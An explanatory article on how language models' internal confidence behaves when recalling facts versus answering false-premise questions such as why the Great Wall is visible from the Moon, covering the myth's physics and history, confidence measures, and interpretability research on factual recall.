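# How a language model's internal confidence differs between recalling a fact and handling a false premise

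## The Great Wall myth and the prompts compared

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it estimates well which words come next in a passage. When a user types a question to a chatbot, a model of this kind writes the reply one fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every fragment it could write next. Researchers use the probabilities of the fragments in the reply, along with several other measures, to gauge the model's confidence. They also study the internal numbers that the model uses to compute these probabilities, which can contain information that never appears in the reply.

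Confidence may behave differently when a model recalls a fact from its training text and when it handles a question with a false premise, which is something untrue that a question takes for granted without asserting it. Three prompts about one subject bring out the contrast:

- the recall question, "In which country is the Great Wall?"
- the direct question, "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?"
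- the false-premise question, "Why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?"

The recall question has a one-word answer, China. A good reply gives it, perhaps with a little context, and does not look for a mistake in the question. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking presuppositions poorly degrades performance on general question answering.

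The direct question requires the model to judge whether the claim is true, and a good reply is "no" with a reason. A bare "no" is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that guessed would be right about half the time, and one that tends to answer "no" would be right more often.

No explanation can correctly answer the false-premise question, because the Great Wall isn't visible from the Moon. A good reply is a premise correction, in which the model points out the false assumption and ideally adds that the Wall is far too narrow to see from there. A bad reply might explain that the Wall is visible because it runs for thousands of kilometres. This false explanation sounds informed because the Wall really is that long.

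Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted its presupposition. One test is to negate the sentence and check what it still takes for granted. "The guide knows why the Wall is visible from the Moon" and "The guide does not know why the Wall is visible from the Moon" both presuppose that the Wall is visible. Asking directly whether the Wall is visible from the Moon leaves the matter open. Presuppositions vary in strength. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions in which stronger presuppositions made models agree more often with users' claims, even when the claims were false.

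Asking both the direct question and the false-premise question helps to explain a wrong reply. A model that gets both wrong may lack the fact. If it answers "no" when asked whether the Wall is visible from space, but gives an explanation when asked why it is visible, it had the fact in at least one setting, and the error must come from how the question's wording affected the reply.

The Great Wall prompts are only an illustration. A literature search found no experiment that recorded a model's internal states on them, so any statement about how a model processes them is inferred from experiments on other questions.

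### Why the Wall is invisible from the Moon

To resolve two points is to see them as separate. The naked eye can do this when the points are about 280 microradians (millionths of a radian) apart, which is close to one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. For small angles, the distance between the points equals the angle in radians multiplied by the distance to the observer. The Moon is about 380,000 km away, so:

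0.00028 × 380,000 km ≈ 106 km

An observer on the Moon could therefore tell two features apart only if they were at least 106 km apart. The Wall is usually less than 6 m wide, about 17,700 times too narrow.

The published figure is very close. López-Gil (2008), in *Is it Really Possible to See the Great Wall of China*, calculated that seeing the Wall from the Moon would require eyesight 17,000 times better than normal, and compared it to seeing a cable 2 cm thick from more than 1,000 km away. At the Moon's minimum distance, which he took as 350,000 km, an eye that resolves exactly one arcminute (291 microradians) can separate features 102 km apart. Dividing that by a wall width of 6 m gives his number. Scientific American's *No, You Can’t See the Great Wall of China from Space* uses one of the wider stretches, at 10 m, and says that someone with very keen vision might resolve half an arcminute.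 Even with both of these assumptions, the Wall is more than 5,000 times too narrow to see from the Moon.

There is a better objection, which is that people do see things they cannot resolve, such as a distant wire against the sky. Detecting a line is easier than resolving its edges. López-Gil cites experiments by Westheimer in which observers detected a black line on a bright background when it was only about 2 arcseconds wide, or roughly 10 microradians. Both limits, worked out for three viewing distances, look like this:

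| Viewing distance | Smallest width a normal eye resolves | Narrowest dark line an eye detects on a bright background |
|---|---|---|
| 160 km, the bottom of low Earth orbit | 45 m | 1.6 m |
| 400 km, roughly the height of the International Space Station | 112 m | 3.9 m |
| 380,000 km, the Moon | 106 km | 3.7 km |

From the Moon, a 6 m wall is about 600 times too narrow even to detect, let alone resolve. From low orbit it is still too narrow to resolve, but in principle it is wide enough to detect if it contrasts strongly with the ground on either side. It usually does not. In NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005), Kamlesh Lulla, the agency's chief scientist for Earth observation, explained that the Wall's materials resemble the surrounding land in colour and texture.

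Astronauts' accounts from low orbit are mixed. Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?* (2008) reports that Eugene Cernan and Ed Lu said they had seen the Wall, while Jeffrey Hoffman, who flew on five space shuttle missions, never did. Yang Liwei, China's first astronaut, did not see it in 2003 either. The Wall is easier to see when the Sun is low and it casts a long shadow, or when snow changes the contrast. Leroy Chiao photographed a stretch of it from the Space Station in November 2004, using a 180 mm lens on a sunny day after a recent snowfall, but he told NASA that he had not seen the Wall himself and was unsure whether the picture showed it.

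López-Gil argues that the Wall is not visible to the naked eye even from 160 km, where he calculates that an observer would need 7.7 times normal acuity. This argument is weaker than his argument about the Moon, because acuity is the ability to resolve detail, and a shadow could provide enough contrast for someone to detect the Wall without resolving it. The reported sightings are not strong evidence either, because they are personal accounts and misidentification is easy. In May 2004, the European Space Agency published what it said was a photograph of the Wall from space, then had to admit that the photograph showed a river.

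"From space" and "from the Moon" need different answers. The Wall is generally not visible to the naked eye from low orbit, though there are a few disputed reports of sightings in unusual light. It is not visible from the Moon. Alan Bean, who walked on the Moon during the Apollo 12 mission, told NASA that no man-made object is visible at that scale. Replies to a prompt that said "from space" would be hard to mark, and the Moon wording avoids this problem.

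### The history of the claim

People made the claim long before anyone could check it. In a 1754 letter comparing the Great Wall with Hadrian's Wall, the English antiquary William Stukeley wrote that the Great Wall "may be discerned at the Moon". Henry Norman, a British journalist who travelled to the Wall, repeated the idea in 1895, but only as part of the Wall's reputation. In 1932 a *Ripley's Believe It or Not!* newspaper cartoon described the Wall as the only human work visible from the Moon. NASA dated the theory to "at least 1938", 184 years after Stukeley's letter.

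People continued to believe the myth after the Moon landings. Neil Armstrong was asked about it repeatedly after 1969 and said he had seen continents, lakes and splotches of white on blue, but nothing man-made. Chinese elementary school textbooks still described the Wall as visible from space when Yang Liwei returned from orbit in 2003. According to Scientific American, many people online were disappointed when he said he had not seen it, and the Ministry of Education moved to revise the books.

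Books, quizzes and school texts assert the Great Wall myth, and a large body of later writing denies it. A model trained on both has been exposed to the false statement many times, which makes a popular myth a special case among false premises.

### Four kinds of faulty question

Researchers have not agreed on one way to classify faulty questions. For models that accept images as well as text, *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts false premises into three main types and thirteen subtypes according to the abilities a model needs to spot them. Questions about facts can usefully be divided by where the evidence against the premise lies.

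A popular myth, such as the Great Wall being visible from the Moon, is a false claim that many people have written down as true. The training text contains both statements of the myth and evidence against it, and the two compete.

An altered fact is a true statement with one element changed, such as a date or a place. For example, "Which spacecraft carried Yang Liwei into orbit in 1993?" changes the year of his flight, which was 2003. If a model has stored the true date, the question will conflict with it. Few texts are likely to have repeated the wrong date.

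A question about an invented entity might ask who designed the Quellmar Gate of the Great Wall, a name made up for this example. The model has no stored fact that contradicts the question. It only lacks information about the gate, much as it would for a real but obscure one.

A formal impossibility contradicts itself, as in "Which section of the Great Wall is longer than the whole Wall?" The contradiction follows from the meanings of the words, so a reader can see it without knowing anything about China.

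When researchers generate questions in bulk, they can mix false premises with unverifiable ones. *MultiHoax* (2025), which introduces a set of false-premise questions that require several linked facts, criticises an earlier method that swapped one name for another in existing questions. A swap may produce a false statement or one that nobody can verify, and a model should respond differently to each.

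False premises also vary a good deal in how hard they are to handle. *MultiHoax* notes that recent models easily handle false-premise questions that earlier models struggled with, so it uses subtler ones. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* says that even models trained to identify and refute false presuppositions struggle to do so reliably, but the studies it cites for this date from 2023. Many sources debunk the Wall myth, so a current model may well correct it. Results from obscure or carefully disguised premises may not apply directly to such a famous example.

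### How a language model produces a reply

Before a language model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries or more. "Wall" might be one token, while a rare name might take four or five.

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the token's hidden state. At first, the hidden state reflects little more than the token's identity and position. The model then passes all the hidden states through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a change to each hidden state and adds it. By the middle of the stack, the hidden state for "Wall" in "the Great Wall" can contain information about the monument in China that the word "wall" alone would not supply.

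Two kinds of component do the work inside a typical layer. A feed-forward network takes each token's hidden state separately and transforms it. An attention head moves information between tokens. For the token at hand, the head computes a weight for that token and for every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then forms a weighted average:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each a is a weight, and each v is a list of numbers that the head computes from one token's hidden state. A large weight means the head copies a lot from that token. A layer contains many heads, which can carry different kinds of information.

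In most current language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The false-premise question about the Moon adds "Why" to the start of the direct question, "is the Great Wall visible from the Moon". Every later token can attend to "Why", so that one word can change all the hidden states that follow it.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

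p(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token probability. For example, if the only candidates after the recall question were "China", "Japan" and "Mongolia", with invented scores of 6, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 98%, 2% and just under 1%. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

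This procedure has no dedicated step for checking whether a question's premise is true. Any check takes place either in the same layers that prepare the answer or in text that the model writes beforehand. Reasoning models have more room for written checks because developers train them to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply.

A next-token probability measures how well a word continues the text, which is narrower than whether the model believes what the text says. Suppose a reply has begun, "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon because of its". Few words fit there, so "length" or "size" could easily receive a very high probability even though the claim is false.

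## How a model's confidence is measured

Most measures of a model's confidence use next-token probabilities. Others use the model's hidden states, or its reply to a follow-up question about its answer. These measures are easy to mix up because researchers call all of them confidence, even though one may measure how likely a particular wording is and another may estimate the model's chance of answering correctly.

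### Ranking and calibration

A useful confidence score is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Researchers usually test this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model's three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its two incorrect answers score 0.7 and 0.5. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

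Only the order of the scores matters here, so halving all five would leave the AUROC at 0.83. Calibration concerns their actual values. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. One summary, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight:

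ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. If it answers 60% of questions correctly and reports 60% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5.

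### Confidence in the words

The simplest score is the mean token log-probability of the answer. For an answer of N tokens, it is:

(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Dividing the log of this probability by the number of tokens offsets the effect. The exponential of the result is a typical probability per token, which is easier to interpret. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, say this correction for length has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

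Token probability only weakly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports typical token probabilities of about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, with heavy overlap between the two groups. The five most confident fabrications all scored about 0.95. Refusals also scored high, because a statement of ignorance can be fluent, predictable text.

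Averaging can also hide low confidence in the token that matters. If a ten-token answer starts with a name that had a probability of 0.1, and the other nine tokens have 0.99 each, the geometric mean is still 0.79. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an example of a false answer about Harry Potter to a request about Obama. The probability is near zero up to the words "Harry Potter", which conflict with the question, and then rises almost to the maximum at "philosopher", because the earlier error makes that word likely.

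First-token entropy avoids averaging by looking only at the start of the answer. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured confidence at the first token with content, skipping punctuation and stock prefixes such as "Answer:". They took the 100 most probable candidates for that token and converted the entropy of their probabilities, H, into a score between 0 and 1, equal to 1 − H/ln 100. They tested the score on trivia questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Its average AUROC, which measures how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones,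 was 0.820. Comparing the meanings of ten extra sampled answers gave 0.793, and asking the model for a confidence figure gave 0.700. The lead over the sampling method was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, so the safer conclusion is that the first-token score did about as well with roughly a tenth of the computation.

First-token entropy works best when the first token commits the model to a name or a date. A longer reply might open with "The", which commits it to very little. The measure is also less reliable when the model declines to answer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), first-token entropy fell close to or below chance in two of three models when the comparison included these abstentions.

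### Confidence in the meaning

"It's China" and "The Great Wall is in China" use different words to give the same answer. Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings across several sampled answers and ignores differences in wording. Farquhar and colleagues computed it in three steps:

1. They drew ten answers to the same question from the model.
2. They used a second language model to group answers that entail each other, so that if either is true in the context of the question, the other must be true.
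3. They added up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computed the entropy over the groups.

The formula has the same form as before, with meanings in place of tokens:

SE = −Σ P(meaning) ln P(meaning)

If token probabilities are unavailable, a simpler version of semantic entropy uses the share of samples in each group. For example, if seven of ten replies to the false-premise question correct the premise and three give the same false explanation, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61 nats.

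Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which counts every new phrasing as variation. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. The Great Wall myth is a common misconception, and they say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned one.

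### Asking the model about its answer

A model can also assess an answer after writing it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay close to 50%, though it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding examples improved calibration. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

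P(IK), short for "probability that I know", estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them. If 20 were correct, they added 20 training examples labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". They then fine-tuned the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label. The predictor trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on filling in a missing word in a story.

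It is hard to say how much of P(IK) is self-knowledge and how much is an estimate of general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) for two models that had learned from different text. Each model's average P(IK) was about 6 percentage points higher on questions that only it answered correctly than on questions that only the other model did. This suggests that a small part of the signal is specific to the model.

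P(IK) also depends on text in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Such a rise is appropriate when the source is reliable, but incorrect hints to maths problems also raised P(IK) somewhat.

Stated confidence is a figure that the model writes in its reply, such as "90%". Anyone can ask for one, even when the developer does not provide access to token probabilities. The model generates the figure the same way it generates the answer, so the figure's accuracy needs testing. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. The models were asked for an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and were told that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. A model that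 guessed at random and always said 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models scored worse.

This comparison can be misleading because the baseline for a Brier score depends on the model's accuracy. If a model is correct a fraction a of the time and reports a as its confidence on every question, its Brier score is a(1 − a). The last column below gives this baseline, calculated from the published accuracies. A score below the baseline means that the model's stated confidence gives users information beyond its average accuracy.

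| Respondent | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on the Brier score, but Claude's score owes more to its confidence figures because Gemini answered more questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored at least as well by giving 69% confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though newer, would have scored much better by giving 55% every time. Its confidence figures were mostly near 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to whether the answer was correct.

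Developers have since released newer models. The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. The benchmark covers spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of specific words from books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day, but it has no category for false premises. A model that scores well can therefore judge its own answers to questions without false premises, but that ability may not carry over to a question like the one about the Moon.

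### Reading confidence from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's hidden states. A common version multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, so the labels determine what the probe measures. A probe trained on whether each answer was correct estimates correctness, while one trained on whether each question has a proper answer as asked estimates answerability, which does not depend on what the model knows.

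A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information, but the model may not use it when it writes a reply. The probe may also have found a shortcut. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that when researchers pool answers to many questions, a probe can succeed by recognising which questions are hard. Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes that shortcut.

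Probes and replies can disagree. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied this in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old. They queried each model directly, comparing the probabilities it gave to a right and a wrong answer, and trained a probe to judge the same answers from its hidden states. GPT-J's accuracy on the three sets of questions was:

| Questions | Direct query | Probe |
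|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK, true and false statements | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so these accuracies set lower and upper limits on how often the two methods disagreed. On CREAK, they disagreed on at least 20.6% of questions, the gap between their accuracies. On SciQ, they disagreed on at least 4.5% and at most 27.3%, the sum of their error rates. The gap on BoolQ is under one point, but the methods may still have disagreed, because a small gap only shows that the query was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

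Most disagreements occurred where the query or the probe was uncertain. Confident contradictions, in which the probe strongly favoured the right answer and the query strongly favoured the wrong one, were rare on BoolQ and SciQ and common enough to matter only on CREAK. But the query's accuracy on CREAK was close to chance, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt would probably change the pattern. The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on similar examples, direct queries beat the probe on SciQ and CREAK. These results are only weak evidence that the models internally represented the truth and wrote something else.

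Later work makes a stronger case that hidden states contain information beyond what the outputs show. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of ranking possible answers in three models and found that internal scores revealed more factual knowledge than any output-based score, with an average relative gap of 40%. But the advantage depends on the task. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a probe beat first-token entropy in all three models tested once abstentions were included, but entropy was better at telling uncertain errors from confident ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simple probe, with an average AUROC of 0.687, did worse than semantic entropy, and that the probe deteriorated when test questions differed from its training questions.

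### Confidence in an answer to a false premise

Token probabilities give P(answer | question), which can be high even when the question's premise has almost no chance of being true. For example, "221B Baker Street" is an almost certain answer to "Where did Sherlock Holmes live?", although Holmes never existed.

For the false-premise question about the Moon, the probability that a model accepts the premise and blames the Wall's length is:

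P(accepts premise | question) × P(length | accepts premise, question)

Multiplying invented values of 0.95 and 0.9 gives about 0.86. Neither factor is the probability that the Wall is visible from the Moon. The first reflects how the model tends to reply to questions worded like this one, which may depend on its knowledge of the Wall but also on a general tendency to answer "why" questions with reasons. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) makes the same distinction between whether an attempted answer succeeds and whether the model should have attempted one.

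The following invented figures illustrate how the usual measures could behave. The answer to the recall question has one obvious opening, "China", with a probability of 0.98, and a single alternative has the other 0.02. A correction could reasonably open with "No", "Actually", "The" or "It", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the last row, the model gives the same false explanation every time. The semantic entropy figures assume that all ten samples in each row have the same meaning.

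| Reply | First-token entropy | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China", to the recall question | 0.10 nats | 0 | Yes |
| A correction with four possible openings | 1.28 nats | 0 | Yes |
| The same false explanation in every sample | 0.10 nats | 0 | No |

On Gabriel and Wang's scale, the recall answer would score 0.98 and the correction 0.72. A monitor that flagged low scores would flag the correction and miss the false explanation. The correction's higher entropy comes entirely from the choice of opening words, so it isn't a sign of doubt about the content. Semantic entropy fixes that mistake, but it gives the false explanation the same perfect score as the truth because it measures only how consistent the answers are.

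Real replies would be harder to group. One correction might say only that the Wall is not visible, while another adds that it is too narrow. The second entails the first, but not vice versa, so a strict comparison would put them in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with a question about the launch of a television service, where their method separated answers that gave only the year from answers that gave the full date. False explanations could also differ, if some attributed the Wall's visibility to its length and others to its brightness.

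Confidence measures can miss errors that a model makes consistently, even on ordinary factual questions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) selected wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same across 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Part of this drop is expected, because semantic entropy measures disagreement and they selected these errors for agreement. But other methods also did worse on consistent errors, with token probability scoring 0.46 to 0.63 and P(True) 0.53 to 0.75. Probes performed best, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 when their training and test questions came from the same dataset.

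Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Tan and colleagues did not establish why, but they suggest that common misconceptions in the training text may be one cause.

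## How a model recalls a known fact

A model that has learned where the Great Wall is should give "China" a high probability and repeat it in every sample. Researchers have traced much of the computation behind answers like this, mostly by disabling one part of a model at a time and measuring how much worse the answer gets.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). For each model, they collected about 1,200 unfinished sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Each sentence gives a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), and the model must supply the attribute (Apple).

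Their account has three steps. For "The Great Wall is in the country of", it would run like this, with invented details about the Wall:

1. **Enriching the subject.** In the early layers, feed-forward networks add information to the hidden state of the subject's last token, "Wall". The state comes to encode many related words, perhaps "China", "dynasty", "Beijing" and "brick".
2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention heads move information from "is in the country" to the final token, "of". The hidden state of "of" now encodes that a country should come next.
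3. **Extracting the attribute.** In the upper layers, attention heads at "of" read the enriched state of "Wall" and pass on "China" instead of "dynasty" or "brick".

To test how information reaches the final token, Geva and colleagues set that token's attention weights on the subject to zero in a run of neighbouring layers, nine at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle-to-upper layers, this reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the token's attention to the rest of the sentence reduced it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drops in earlier layers. They concluded that information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. The order was the same when the sentence mentioned the relation first, as in "In which country is the Great Wall?"

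To study the enrichment step, the researchers converted the hidden state of the subject's last token into word probabilities, as if it came from the final layer. They then checked how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the feed-forward updates in ten consecutive early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

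Extraction was also detectable in the attention updates. In 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, the update from at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top word. That figure fell to 30.2% when the final token could not attend to the subject. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent word. Replacing the enriched subject states with less developed ones from early layers reduced extraction by up to half.

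Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar route in the newer Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Using activation patching, they ran the model on a prompt naming an entity it doesn't know, replaced hidden states one place at a time with those from a run on a known entity, and measured how far the known entity's answer recovered. States that restore the answer must carry information it needs.

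The account is incomplete even for simple facts. Attention layers produced the answer in about two thirds of GPT-2's sentences, and feed-forward networks produced it in some. Converting a hidden state into words is approximate, especially in early layers. Geva and colleagues studied only correct completions, so their experiments do not show what happens when someone asks a "why" question and no explanation exists.

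### How recall produces confidence

Some attention heads hardly use the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", which attend to the relation and promote many attributes that fit it. After "is in the country of", such a head would promote the names of countries regardless of the subject. This explains why incorrect answers of the right type appear among a model's top candidates.

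The effect on confidence is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the relation adds 3 to the scores of "China", "Japan" and "Mongolia", and the subject adds another 4 to "China" alone. If these are the only candidates, then:

p(China) = e⁷ / (e⁷ + e³ + e³) ≈ 0.96

Without the subject's contribution, each country would have a probability of one third, and the model would still produce a country, but with low confidence. A strong link between subject and attribute therefore gives high confidence in the answer. The calculation is the same whether or not the link is true, so the model could produce a false answer in the same way. Other attention heads may also disrupt recall when a question contains a false premise.

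### How a model registers a familiar subject

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal that separates subjects a model can recall facts about from subjects it can't. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction, often called a feature, and b is a constant. Most of the activations a are zero for any token, so researchers can look for a pattern in the text that activates a feature.

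They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. The features that best separated the two groups across all four kinds of entity were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and on "20 Angry Men".

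Ferrando and colleagues showed that these features affect replies by steering the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its hidden states while it runs. Without steering, the smaller Gemma chat model declined some questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown.

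The same features also affect recall. Attention heads that extract attributes attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention even for known names. But these interventions were large, adding directions about twice the size of the hidden states they changed. The effects on replies were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

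Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active when the assistant says it lacks information, and also when it questions or corrects a user's premise. Features that respond to the chat format switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default, while features for known entities and known answers suppress it.

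When a user asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the suppression worked and the model answered "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name seemingly random sports, including chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

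Unexpectedly, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, although Ferrando and colleagues had managed something similar in Gemma. The Anthropic researchers also needed strong interventions to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

A signal that a name is familiar doesn't guarantee that the model has the particular fact. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, when asked.

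Some of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and the model eventually declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper of his. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from his field was a plausible guess.

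The cases line up as follows. The last row is an inference, since these experiments did not include the Great Wall.

| Question | Is the name familiar? | Is there a known answer? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Yes | Yes | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | No | No | Declines |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | No | No | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | No | Names a paper he did not write |
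| Why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon? | Yes | No, because the premise is false | Possibly a false explanation |

The Great Wall is a very familiar subject. If it activates known-entity features, they would suppress the "can't answer" features, which are also active when the assistant corrects a premise. The model could then accept a false premise about the Wall because the subject is familiar, regardless of what the premise claims. A question about an invented person would be more likely to leave the "can't answer" features active, as they are by default. The effect of asking about the invented Quellmar Gate of the Great Wall is harder to predict, because the question combines an unknown name with a very familiar one.

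This inference may not hold, because Ferrando and colleagues tested no monuments and Anthropic's examples concern people. A model may also have learned from texts that debunk the myth to connect "Great Wall" and "Moon" with a correction, so it could reply well even if its default to decline is off.

### Predicting a correct answer before the model writes it

Familiarity is a rough guide to whether an answer will be right. Probes trained directly on correctness are more specific, and some work before the model has written a word. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the end of each question from models in three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the average state for questions the model went on to answer correctly with the average for those it got wrong:

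d = mean(h, correct) − mean(h, incorrect)

A question scores highly if its hidden state lies far along the direction d. The direction came from general trivia questions, but it also predicted whether models would answer other sets of knowledge questions correctly. On those sets, it did better than the models' stated confidence and predictors without access to hidden states. When models replied "I don't know" without being prompted to, the questions tended to have low scores.

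The trivia direction worked poorly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but hidden states can still contain information about success in maths. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes trained on maths and code questions reached an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings, even before the model had written anything. The difficulty seems to be transferring a probe from one skill to another.

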